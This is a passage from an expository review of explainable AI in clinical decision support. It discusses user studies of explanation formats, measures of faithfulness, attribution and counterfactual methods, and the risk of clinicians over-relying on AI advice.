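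The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of help. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The rest also saw either a heat map of the image regions that contributed to the prediction, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a written rationale by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The table shows how much each kind of help changed the lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

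| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written rationale made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Their overall accuracy improved because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same, people would do worse with the rationale than with the bare prediction once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The rationale led to the highest overall accuracy of any explanation, but it was the worst for catching the AI's mistakes. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, while accuracy on melanomas, the dangerous case, rose by only about one point.

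The rationales seldom contained anything invented, but more often applied a real criterion to a feature that was faint or only partly present. In one case where the AI mistook a mole for a melanoma, the rationale was that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a real warning sign. Lay people had trouble telling good text from bad. When the AI was right, written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor still raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps with the same rating.

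Physicians reacted differently. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without help and in about 33% with the AI. The prediction alone improved their accuracy most (by 25.8 percentage points) and the written rationale least (17.7), although this difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, no kind of help changed their accuracy much. The rationale's one advantage was that their confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without the AI.

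Orson Xu, the lead author, attributes the contrast to how each group uses an explanation. He told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from his department, Columbia DBMI, he adds that for less experienced users the explanation itself may become part of the evidence.

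This is plausible, but the physicians' steadiness is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Their accuracy was so low to begin with that wrong suggestions could not reduce it much. Lay people were right about 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers, so their accuracy could fall much further. Better evidence is that 320 medical students who did the physicians' task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

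The timing of the AI's answer also mattered. Xu and colleagues call people "deferential" if they were right only on images where the AI was right. Among physicians who received the written rationale, the share of deferential people was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came before their own. The label is imperfect because it would also include a physician who ignored the AI's mistake and made a different one. Ward alarms are usually designed to come first, so even an experienced nurse may not yet have an opinion to check the alarm against.

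The experiments support the panel's high rating for "user-aware", though not conclusively. The kind of help with the best average differed between the two groups, which suggests that designers should not give everyone the same explanation. But the overall differences between kinds of help were not statistically significant within either group, and nobody compared a tailored explanation with an untailored one. Xu and colleagues suggest showing the public similar images, because comparing them takes effort. In their data, however, the prediction alone did less harm than similar images when the AI was wrong.

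### A need that changes with experience

The same person may also need less explanation over time. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They concluded that explanations are critical for initial trust in such a tool and matter less once clinicians know it and have found it useful. Six of the 14 said the need for explanation depends on the complexity of the patient's condition or the decision. Two said it depends on experience, and one senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff.

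None of the 14 participants had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work. Eleven had used simpler decision aids, and three worked with paper charts. Their view that explanations will matter less as clinicians get used to the tool is therefore a prediction, and confirming it would require a study that follows clinicians over months.

The interviewers also showed the clinicians two explanation methods that named different factors for the same alert. In one case, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that had set off the hospital's existing warning score, and the second method left it out. This did not bother the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate. But every alert they saw was accurate, so we can't tell from their answers what they would do with a bad explanation of a false alarm, which is when they would most need a good one. A clinician who has stopped reading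 explanations because the tool is usually right will also find it hard to notice when it is wrong.

Trust can also vary from one patient to the next. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician would open the explanation only if the model's risk level differed from their own impression of the patient. A designer who knows this clinician's profession, experience and purpose still cannot predict when the clinician will want an explanation.

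### Means and ends

If "selected", "interactive" and "time-aware" are ways of achieving fit, we would expect their importance to depend on the circumstances. Kyrimi and colleagues gave this reason for the attributes' lower ratings. Suppose every explanation must fit its user. Conversation is one way to achieve this and a well-chosen printed sheet is another, so conversation is not essential in general, but it is as essential as fit when nothing else would work.

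A physician may think a ward patient is at low risk and want to know why the model disagrees. If the model has three features, a sheet listing each one's value, time and weight can answer almost any question she might have about the calculation. The neural network of Brown and colleagues has 55 features and no readable weights. A sheet that answered every possible question about it would be far too long to read at a bedside, and a short one might leave out the reading she doubts, so she needs to be able to ask about it.

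The physician can also ask a person instead of a computer. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital where two specially trained nurses monitored a sepsis model and translated its output into actions for the doctors treating each patient. A nurse who answers questions meets the panel's definition of "interactive" as well as software does. Some form of interaction is essential in this case, so a hospital with neither the software nor the nurses cannot give the physician an explanation that fits.

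The value of selection also depends on the user. The night nurse cannot use 55 contributions, so an explanation for her must leave most of them out, but a developer looking for a fault may need one that the software omitted. An attribute that is indispensable to one user and harmful to another should not be listed as essential for everyone, so the panel's lower rating of selection seems right.

The argument doesn't justify the low rating of "time-aware", because an explanation must fit the time users have to suit them.

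The panelists may have been thinking in terms of means and ends, but this is uncertain. Their comments are consistent with it, and so is their request for more interaction once they saw real explanations. A further round could test the idea by asking them to rate "interactive" for the physician who disagrees with the 55-feature model. If the rating stayed near 75%, they must have had another reason for placing interactivity below fit.

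## Essential attributes of content: understandable, informative, faithful, objective and open about uncertainty

An explanation can suit its users, their purpose and their decision but still misrepresent the model. The panel's other five essential attributes, which Kyrimi and colleagues group under "content", concern the information itself. An explanation should be understandable (94%), informative (94%), open about uncertainty (91%), faithful (84%) and objective (81%).

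### Clear explanations that leave a gap

An explanation can be understandable without being informative, because users can understand it and still not learn what they need to know. For example, "This patient's measurements are worrying" is clear but useless to a nurse who already knew that from the alarm.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap in a real tool. CORONET estimates how severe COVID-19 will be in a patient with cancer and recommends admission or discharge. The researchers gave 23 healthcare professionals five invented cases with only the recommendation and a score, then five more with an explanation made up of a bar chart of SHAP attributions and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones. Eighteen of the 23 found the bar chart easy to interpret. But 13 said the explanations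 had not changed their understanding of when and why the tool goes wrong, and four understood this less well than before.

The reason may be that CORONET considers only the severity of COVID-19, so it can recommend sending home a patient who has a dangerous complication of chemotherapy. An attribution divides credit for a prediction among the features the model uses, so even an accurate bar chart cannot show that something important is missing. The professionals therefore needed a sentence about what the tool ignores.

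An objective explanation leaves as little as possible to the user's interpretation. "High oxygen requirement" may suggest 30% to one nurse and 60% to another, whereas "40%, compared with 21% in room air" means the same to both. An objective explanation can still be unclear, for example when it gives attributions in log-odds.

It is harder to be objective about what a user may conclude. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever provides an explanation should attach a card stating which conclusions are valid. A card for the ward alarm might read, "These contributions compare the patient with a healthy person, not with the average patient on this ward." The provider would then be responsible for preventing misreadings that the nurse now has to avoid alone.

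### Faithful, plausible and transparent

A faithful explanation matches what the model does with its inputs, while a plausible one seems reasonable to a clinician. A nurse would readily believe an explanation of the alarm that put heart rate first, because a fast heart rate is a common sign of deterioration. But the explanation would be false, because the ward formula doesn't include heart rate.

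Comparing explanations with experts' judgement therefore tests plausibility. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 comparison of seven heat-map methods with human experts, who marked the signs of ten conditions on X-rays. The heat maps did worse, perhaps because they misrepresented the models, or perhaps because they correctly showed that the models relied on the wrong part of the image.

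The panel rated "transparent" as only desirable (72%). A transparent explanation helps the user understand the model's logic and possibly notice that it is wrong, so transparency depends on the user as well as the model. A printout of every weight in the neural network of Brown and colleagues would be completely faithful, but no clinician could follow the model's logic from it. If someone has entered the ward patient's oxygen wrongly, adding "value received: 40%" to the faithful attribution makes it more transparent, because a nurse who can see that the patient has no mask will spot the error.

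*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues for transparency because practitioners who understand how a model reached its recommendation can weigh it against their own judgement, and may improve their practice by doing so. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2025) accepts that explanation methods can describe how a model works, but considers them poorly suited to judging whether the model makes sense, because that depends on the real biology. Both may be right, since a nurse can notice a wrong oxygen value without knowing any biology but would need to know a good deal to decide whether lactate's weight of 0.5 is justified.

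### Two kinds of uncertainty

The ward patient's 26% already expresses uncertainty about what will happen to her, but the figure itself may also be imprecise. If few patients in the training data resembled her, a fair statement might be "between 15% and 40%". The panel's attribute covers this uncertainty about the prediction, and clinicians seem to want to know about it. In the CORONET study, 22 of the 23 professionals wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was. Twenty wanted to know which features had contributed, though Wysocki and colleagues could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. CORONET doesn't report its uncertainty, so they could not test whether knowing it helps.

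An explanation can be uncertain even when the prediction is not. Suppose a hospital trains a model five times on different samples of its patients. Every version puts one patient's risk between 25% and 27%, but lactate contributes 4 percentage points in one version and 12 in another. This can happen if breathing rate and lactate usually rise together, because the data don't determine how much weight each should get.

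Brankovic and colleagues recommend measuring this kind of uncertainty in either of two ways. Developers can repeatedly resample the data and recompute the explanations, which is quick but mainly shows the effect of which patients happened to be in the sample. Or they can retrain the model with different random starting points and samples, which captures more of the uncertainty. A developer who suspects that the model relies too heavily on lactate needs to see the range of 4 to 12. The night nurse may be better off without it, since she only has to decide whether the alarm is well founded.

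### Measuring faithfulness by removing features

There is no list of a neural network's true reasons, so researchers check an explanation by removing the features it picks out and measuring how far the prediction falls. This fall is called comprehensiveness and should be large. They also measure the fall after removing the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, which is called sufficiency and, despite the name, should be small.

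On the ward, removing a feature can mean resetting it to its reference value. The table compares a true explanation of the 26% risk with the plausible but false one about heart rate.

| Features the explanation picks out | Fall when we remove them | Fall when we remove the others |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate and lactate | 21.4 points (to 4.5%) | 14.0 points (to 11.9%) |
| Heart rate and oxygen | 14.0 points (to 11.9%) | 21.4 points (to 4.5%) |

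*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two falls into one score by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency. The true explanation scores 0.214 × 0.860 = 0.18, and the false one scores 0.140 × 0.786 = 0.11.

The test is unreliable when the altered patient could not exist. If the software removed a feature by setting it to zero, the ward patient would have a respiratory rate of zero, and the formula would give her a risk of only 2.5% even though she had stopped breathing. Average values are safer, but they can also produce impossible combinations. If a patient in shock has a blood pressure of 70 over 40, replacing only the diastolic value with an average of 75 gives 70 over 75. No patient in the training data looked like this, so the model's output is arbitrary and is little evidence of how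 it reached its prediction for the real patient.

SHAP has the same weakness, since it also fills in missing features with values from elsewhere. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that someone can exploit this weakness to manipulate the attributions. Cinà and colleagues repeat the recommendation to exclude unrealistic patients from the calculation.

Redundant features cause another problem. Suppose an alarm sounds when a patient's respiratory rate is at least 24 or her lactate is at least 3, and she meets both conditions. "She is breathing fast" is a true and sufficient reason for the alarm. But if we remove her respiratory rate, the alarm still sounds because of her lactate, so the explanation scores zero.

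### Six methods on hospital records

These flaws matter less when the aim is to compare methods with each other and with chance. Fan and colleagues made such a comparison using MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They trained three neural networks to predict death, three for length of stay, and three for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They used each method to explain about 1,000 predictions and compared the results with features highlighted at random.

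| Method | How it assigns credit | Networks on which it beat random highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | combines the network's attention weights with its sensitivity to them | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature on the way from a reference to the patient | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | averages the effect of adding each feature | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | corrects sensitivities for the way attention layers compensate for changes | 7 of 9 |
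| DeepLIFT | passes differences from a reference back through the network layer by layer | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | fits a simple weighted sum to altered copies of the patient | 6 of 9 |

LIME is among the best-known explanation methods, so it is alarming that it did worse than random highlighting on three of the nine networks. SHAP always did better than chance, but it did worse than Integrated Gradients on seven networks. Chefer did better than Integrated Gradients on four of the six networks where both could run, but it only works on networks with attention layers, which compute how much weight to give each part of the record.

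Fan and colleagues therefore suggest building attention into clinical models. When they added it to one type of network, accuracy barely changed. However, the network's F1 score for ketoacidosis, which reflects how well a model finds rare cases without raising false alarms, dropped from 0.17 to 0.06. Both scores are poor, but a hospital should check for such a loss before changing a model to make it easier to explain.

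They also recommend against SHAP and LIME because both are slow. Explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME, which is a serious obstacle to auditing a model on a whole population of patients. The delay matters much less at the bedside, because 300 hours is about 8 seconds per prediction, and a nurse who has just heard an alarm could wait that long.

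### Why methods disagree

Two methods can give different attributions for the same prediction and both be right. Suppose a score multiplies breathing by the square of lactate, with each scaled so that a healthy person has 0 and the patient has 1. Her score is 1 × 1² = 1, and we want to divide it between the two features.

SHAP gives each feature one half because whichever is added second gets all the credit, and SHAP averages over both orders. Integrated Gradients instead raises both features together from 0 to 1 in small steps and adds up how sensitive the score is to each. Lactate gets two thirds and breathing one third, because the score squares lactate and so is more sensitive to it. Both answers are correct under different definitions of "contribution", and the removal test can't distinguish between them because removing either feature takes the score to 0.

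Methods can also disagree because they take shortcuts. LIME's explanation depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each altered copy of the patient's data. DeepLIFT is fast, but it can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every possible patient. The panel defined faithfulness as matching the relation between inputs and outputs. That relation is identical for these two networks, so it's hard to see how both attributions could be faithful in that sense.

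Some disagreements between methods are harmless. Brankovic and colleagues point out that vital signs are closely related, so one method may emphasise respiratory rate and another oxygen flow when both indicate trouble with breathing. They suggest combining several methods by vote or weighted average, but an average is hard to interpret. In the example above, it would give lactate seven twelfths of the credit, which is not what either method is designed to measure.

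### Faithful without being robust

A robust explanation withstands small changes to the input that don't change the output. The panel rated robustness as only desirable (75%), and an explanation can be faithful without being robust.

Suppose a model gives a risk of 26% to patients who breathe at least 26 times a minute and have a lactate of at least 3. It also gives 26% to patients who breathe more slowly but receive at least 40% oxygen. The ward patient meets both the lactate and oxygen thresholds, so her risk is 26% whether she breathes 26 or 25 times a minute, but the reason changes from her breathing and lactate to her oxygen. A faithful explanation therefore has to change completely, even though a nurse counting breaths could easily be out by one. If the software instead displayed "she is breathing fast" for every patient, the explanation would be perfectly robust but often false.

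Robustness matters because people generalise from explanations. Günther and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a loan applicant she would get the loan if she had $14,000 in her account. She naturally assumes that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold after she has spent two years saving. If the model is irregular enough, both assumptions can be wrong even though the explanation was correct. The applicant cannot tell whether the bank's model is this irregular, so the cards Günther and colleagues propose state the range within which an explanation remains valid.

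The panel was probably right to put faithfulness first. When a faithful explanation changes erratically, the fault is in the model, and smoothing the explanation would hide it. But nurses need to know that the reasons given for an alarm can change overnight even when the patient's condition hasn't.

### When a clear explanation is less faithful

A short explanation has to leave things out. If the nurse sees only respiratory rate and lactate, she has two reasons to read instead of three, but she doesn't see that oxygen contributed 0.95 of the 2.95 increase in log-odds. Adding that the two features shown account for about two thirds of the increase easily fixes this.

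Features that work together are a bigger problem. Removing either feature from the score that multiplies breathing by the square of lactate would reduce the score to zero, but "half each", though easy to understand, suggests that the score would only halve. An accurate explanation would have to show that the features only matter together. With 55 features there are 1,485 possible pairs, and larger groups can interact too, so nobody could read a complete account at a bedside.

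The designers of CORONET faced this conflict. During development, they checked how well the explanation reflected what the model had learned, but they kept the result off the screen because they thought the extra mental effort would cancel its benefit. That made the screen easier to read, but users could not tell how closely the explanation matched the model. Kyrimi and colleagues also accept some loss, arguing that explanations should offer a glimpse of the model's reasoning rather than a full description. A white-box model like the ward formula avoids the conflict, provided it is accurate enough for the job.

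### The argument about false reassurance

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that explanations added to a model after training cannot justify trust in its output for an individual patient. Such an explanation may be inaccurate, and even when it is accurate, the method "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean" (quoted by Günther and colleagues). People tend to favour explanations that confirm what they already believe, so a clinician may become more confident without better reason to be. Babic and colleagues, who made a similar argument that year, call the result "ersatz understanding" in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. Ghassemi and colleagues wanted hospitals to rely on thorough validation of the model instead of these explanations.

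Despite her criticism of explanations, Ghassemi thinks developers should use them to audit models for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on one of her talks. An auditor can look for patterns across thousands of patients and check them against the data, which a nurse with one patient and a few minutes can't do.

Cinà and colleagues reply that every technology can fail, and that users can learn to deal with the failures. They note that many researchers misuse p-values, but nobody concludes that science should give up significance tests. They add that clinicians already weigh conflicting evidence, such as a scan that suggests infection and a blood test that doesn't, and can treat an explanation as one more piece of evidence. The comparison with p-values also weakens their case, because researchers went on misusing p-values despite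 decades of training. Cinà and colleagues have since made their own claim more modest. In the 2022 version of their paper they called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control", and in the 2025 version they call it "a useful tool".

Later experiments show the danger is real. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from X-rays and case descriptions. Biased models could mislead them even when explanations were available. In the CORONET study, professionals who agreed with the tool decided in a median of 38 seconds with an explanation and 48 without. The explanations may have reassured them, but the cases with explanations came second, so practice could also have made them faster.

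For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions, saw the assistant's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answers, and could then change their own answers. When a physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the assistant's answer. If they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23.

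The physicians had reason to trust answers with supportive citations. The assistant was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated its citations found at least one supportive, and 66% of the time otherwise. Overall, the assistance corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 right ones wrong. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive citations at random. Wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more tempting for other reasons, so the citations may not account for the whole difference. A citation gives evidence for an answer without showing how the model reached it, so the study is more relevant to Ghassemi's worry about overconfidence than to the accuracy of explanation methods.

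*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a recent review, still finds that explanations added after training are unstable, inconsistent and of limited fidelity. The evidence as a whole supports Ghassemi's warning about individual patients, but not the stronger conclusion that clinicians never benefit from seeing reasons.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) seems to show such a benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from OpenAI's GPT-4. Each case had a short description and one or two scans.

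| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their data support this only in comparison with the list. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the bare diagnosis and 80% with the list. The list may have done badly because five named options look complete and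 discourage people from thinking of a sixth.

Part of the advantage over the bare diagnosis probably comes from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step gave it one more correct answer out of 20. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so this one answer could have raised their accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the model was right. It was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, but this also removed the cases where advice could make the most difference.

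This may be why the result differs from the dermatology experiments of Xu and colleagues, where a written rationale helped physicians no more than the prediction alone. In dermatology, the formats accompanied the same kind of prediction, while in radiology the format also changed the diagnosis. The readers also differed. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and were working in their own specialty, whereas the primary care physicians rarely diagnosed the skin diseases correctly without help. A radiologist who reads that a patient has masses in the liver can check the scan for them. Chance may also have played a part, since each radiology group had only 23 to 30 people.

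Nobody tested whether the steps were the model's own reasoning. In the published example, GPT-4 first gives its diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that has spread, and then lists the findings that support it. A language model writes text in order, so steps written after the diagnosis cannot have produced the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues themselves cite evidence that such explanations can be unfaithful, and unfaithful explanations are little help in verifying how a model reasons.

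The radiologists may have benefited anyway. Someone who wants to know whether a diagnosis is right can check a good medical argument against the scan, even if the model did not follow it. Faithfulness may not be essential for this purpose, despite its 84%. But a developer who wants to know why the model missed a melanoma would be misled by an argument the model never followed, and would look for the fault in the wrong place.

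## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

An explanation can be clear, faithful and suited to its user, and still answer a question she didn't ask. The panel considered two attributes that concern which question an explanation answers, and rated both desirable but not essential. A contrastive explanation answers "why x and not y?" (72%), and a counterfactual explanation answers "what would happen if?" (66%).

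### Why this diagnosis and not that one?

Suppose a model scores three possible causes of breathlessness and names the highest-scoring one. An elderly patient is breathless and has no fever, and her doctor hears crackles in her lungs.

| Finding | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No fever | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Crackles | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 1 |

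The model predicts heart failure. If the doctor expected pneumonia, she needs to know why the model scored heart failure higher, and the reason is that the patient has no fever, which accounts for the whole two-point gap. If she expected asthma, the reason is that the patient has crackles. An attribution for heart failure would put breathlessness first because it adds the most to that score, but breathlessness doesn't explain either difference because it adds equally to the scores for all three diagnoses.

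*Why this and not that?* (2025) defines contrastive explanations in formal logic and likewise leaves out whatever the two cases share. For example, an explanation of how cats differ from dogs would not mention that cats can't fly, since dogs can't either. The approach draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q.

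People who ask "why x rather than y?" often leave y unstated. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), people tend to ask for an explanation when something strikes them as abnormal, and they want to know why the normal thing did not happen. When a nurse asks about an alarm, y is probably "no alarm", but the nurse might also mean "why now and not an hour ago?" An attribution's y is its reference patient, which may not be the comparison the nurse has in mind.

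### What would happen if?

A nurse might ask what the ward patient's risk would be if the patient were breathing 30 times a minute instead of 26. The software only has to rerun the model with the new rate, which gives a risk of 34%. This explanation is counterfactual but not contrastive, because the alarm sounds at both rates and the nurse hasn't asked why the model gave one output rather than another.

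An explanation can also be contrastive without being counterfactual. Suppose the nurse asks why the alarm sounded for this patient and not for the man in the next bed, who has the same lactate but breathes 16 times a minute on room air. "She is breathing faster and needs extra oxygen" is a good answer. It compares two real patients but doesn't specify how much either measurement would have to change for her alarm to stop.

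A question can combine both kinds by asking what would have had to be different for y to happen instead of x. *Why this and not that?* defines the answer as three statements, which should be as short as possible: a fact that would change, its replacement, and the background that stays the same. The background must lead to x and not y when combined with the fact, and to y and not x when combined with the replacement. For the alarm, the background is "oxygen is 40% and lactate is 3", the fact is "respiratory rate is 26", and the replacement is "respiratory rate is 22".

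Most software for counterfactual explanations answers this combined question. It starts from a desired output and searches for an input that produces it.

### Finding the smallest change

A good counterfactual stays close to the real patient. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed for finding one:

minimise over c, maximise over λ: λ × (f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

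Here x is the patient's data, c is an altered copy, f(c) is the model's output for the copy, T is the target output, and d is the distance between c and x. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the target. Because λ can grow without limit, the search rejects any copy that misses the target and returns the closest one that reaches it.

The ward alarm sounds at a risk of 20%, so the target is a risk just below that. Changing one feature is enough to lower the patient's log-odds from −1.05 to below −1.386 (a 20% risk).

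| Change | New log-odds | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate from 26 to 22 | −1.45 | 19.0% |
| Delivered oxygen from 40% to 33% | −1.40 | 19.8% |
| Lactate from 3 to 2.3 | −1.40 | 19.8% |

All three answers are correct. To decide which change is smallest, we have to compare four breaths with seven percentage points of oxygen and 0.7 units of lactate, and that requires a common scale. A usual solution is to divide each change by the amount the feature typically varies between patients, and add up the results. If the typical variation is 4 breaths, 12 points of oxygen and 1 unit of lactate, the distance is

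d = |change in rate| / 4 + |change in oxygen| / 12 + |change in lactate| / 1

The respiratory answer then has a distance of 1.0, the lactate answer 0.70 and the oxygen answer 0.58, so the software shows oxygen. On a ward where few patients need extra oxygen, the typical variation might be only 5 points. The oxygen answer would then have a distance of 1.4, and the software would show lactate.

Squaring each term before adding gives several small changes a smaller total distance than one large change. With the original variations, the best answer now combines a rate of 25, oxygen at 37% and a lactate of 2.8. For the same model and the same patient, the best answer therefore depends on how "close" is defined.

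Clinicians can notice this arbitrariness without seeing the formula. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands and showed them a simple example of each type of explanation. One interviewee objected that there are endless other possible patients, and asked why anyone should look at this particular one. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) raises the related problem that a change may take the user more or less effort than the designer assumes. It reports studies with 20 crowd workers and then 41 people in invented credit applications, and proposes measuring each change by the effort it would require of the user.

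*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) describes two later methods that handle the choice of counterfactual differently. DiCE returns several counterfactuals that differ from each other, while NICE keeps the number of changes small by copying in new values one feature at a time, in order of importance. Showing several counterfactuals makes the choice more visible to the user, but also gives them more to read.

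### Keeping the answer possible

An unrestricted search for a counterfactual can return a patient who couldn't exist or whom nobody could become. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes such results being shown to clinicians and regulators, whom the UK medicines regulator had convened to look at models of heart-attack risk. One model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The explanation software looked for the nearest path through the trees that led to a different prediction. For one high-risk patient with angina, type 2 diabetes and erectile dysfunction, the resulting counterfactual removed all three conditions and made the patient younger.

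The group objected that age, sex and much of a medical history are difficult or impossible to change. A designer can prevent the search from changing these features, but then the remaining changes may not be enough to alter the prediction. Some patients have no achievable counterfactual, and it would be better to tell them so than to suggest a change they cannot make.

The results were more useful for the Framingham score, a long-established estimate of heart risk. In *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (2026), 47% of the counterfactuals for patients at moderate or high risk changed one feature and another 35% changed two. Blood pressure and total cholesterol each appeared in over 40% of these counterfactuals. The researchers also computed which facts were sufficient for each patient's classification, and age and blood pressure each appeared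 among them more than 90% of the time. People therefore need different explanations depending on whether they want to know why a patient is at high risk or what could lower the score.

Values that are each realistic can still combine to describe an impossible patient, as can also happen in tests of faithfulness. Designers can reduce this problem by copying whole segments of data from real patients, as in a study of heart recordings described below.

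### The oxygen counterfactual

For the ward patient, the closest counterfactual was "if delivered oxygen were 33%, the alarm would not sound". Anyone can check this by entering 33 and running the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider this an advantage over explanations that approximate a complex model with a simpler one, because software can compute a counterfactual exactly and users needn't worry about where an approximation is inaccurate.

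The same sentence would be dangerous as advice. The patient receives 40% oxygen because she needs it, and the model treats that need as a sign of illness. If a nurse turned the oxygen down to 33%, the alarm would stop, but the patient might no longer get enough oxygen. The respiratory answer has a similar flaw, since a sedative could slow her breathing to 22 without making her healthier.

The condition "if delivered oxygen were 33%" is ambiguous. It can mean "if she *needed* only 33%", which describes a less sick patient for whom the alarm should stay silent, or "if we *gave* her only 33%", which describes an action. The model's output is the same in both cases because the model receives only the number.

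The example counterfactual that Brown and colleagues published also lowered delivered oxygen, so this isn't limited to toy models. Their example lowered heart rate and respiratory rate too, and raised blood pressure. Four changes in a healthy direction look more like a description of a healthier patient than a change in oxygen alone does, so their example is probably harder to mistake for an instruction. The study didn't test whether anyone would interpret it as one.

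A designer could bar the search from changing treatments. This would prevent the dangerous sentence, but it would also hide that oxygen contributed about a third of the rise in the patient's log-odds. It would be better to keep that information and write, "The alarm would not sound for a similar patient who needed only 33% oxygen." Determining whether any change would help her requires a causal model.

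In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed the main counterfactual algorithms and found that they don't rest on a formal theory of causation, so their explanations may present chance correlations as causes. One clinician interviewed by Röber and colleagues saw the appeal of using counterfactuals to improve a patient's prognosis, but the interviews also raised the problem that what changes the model's prediction doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

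### Nurses and physicians compare three types of explanation

Brown and colleagues compared counterfactuals with attributions and rules for their model of ward patients. They created new cases by altering some of the values in the records of five patients in the 5% at highest risk. A clinician confirmed that the cases were realistic and looked high-risk. The 39 participants included 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who did not state a role.

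For each case, participants looked at a table of 13 features and ranked the five they thought were the most important signs of danger. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order. After each one, they could revise their ranking, and they rated their agreement with statements about the explanation from −2 to +2.

The counterfactuals came from a method called CoMTE, which replaces as few of the patient's features as possible, usually three to five, with another patient's to bring the risk out of the top 5%. Each replacement covered a measurement's whole time course, so participants saw the altered curves drawn over the patient's real ones.

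| Average response after each case | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the model's predictions" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features whose rank the participant changed | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did best on every measure. After adjustment for the order of the explanations and the participants' backgrounds, they led the ratings by about 0.2 points, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. In a final questionnaire, participants judged each type of explanation as a whole. Attributions still had the highest averages, but only their lead in how much participants felt influenced was statistically significant.

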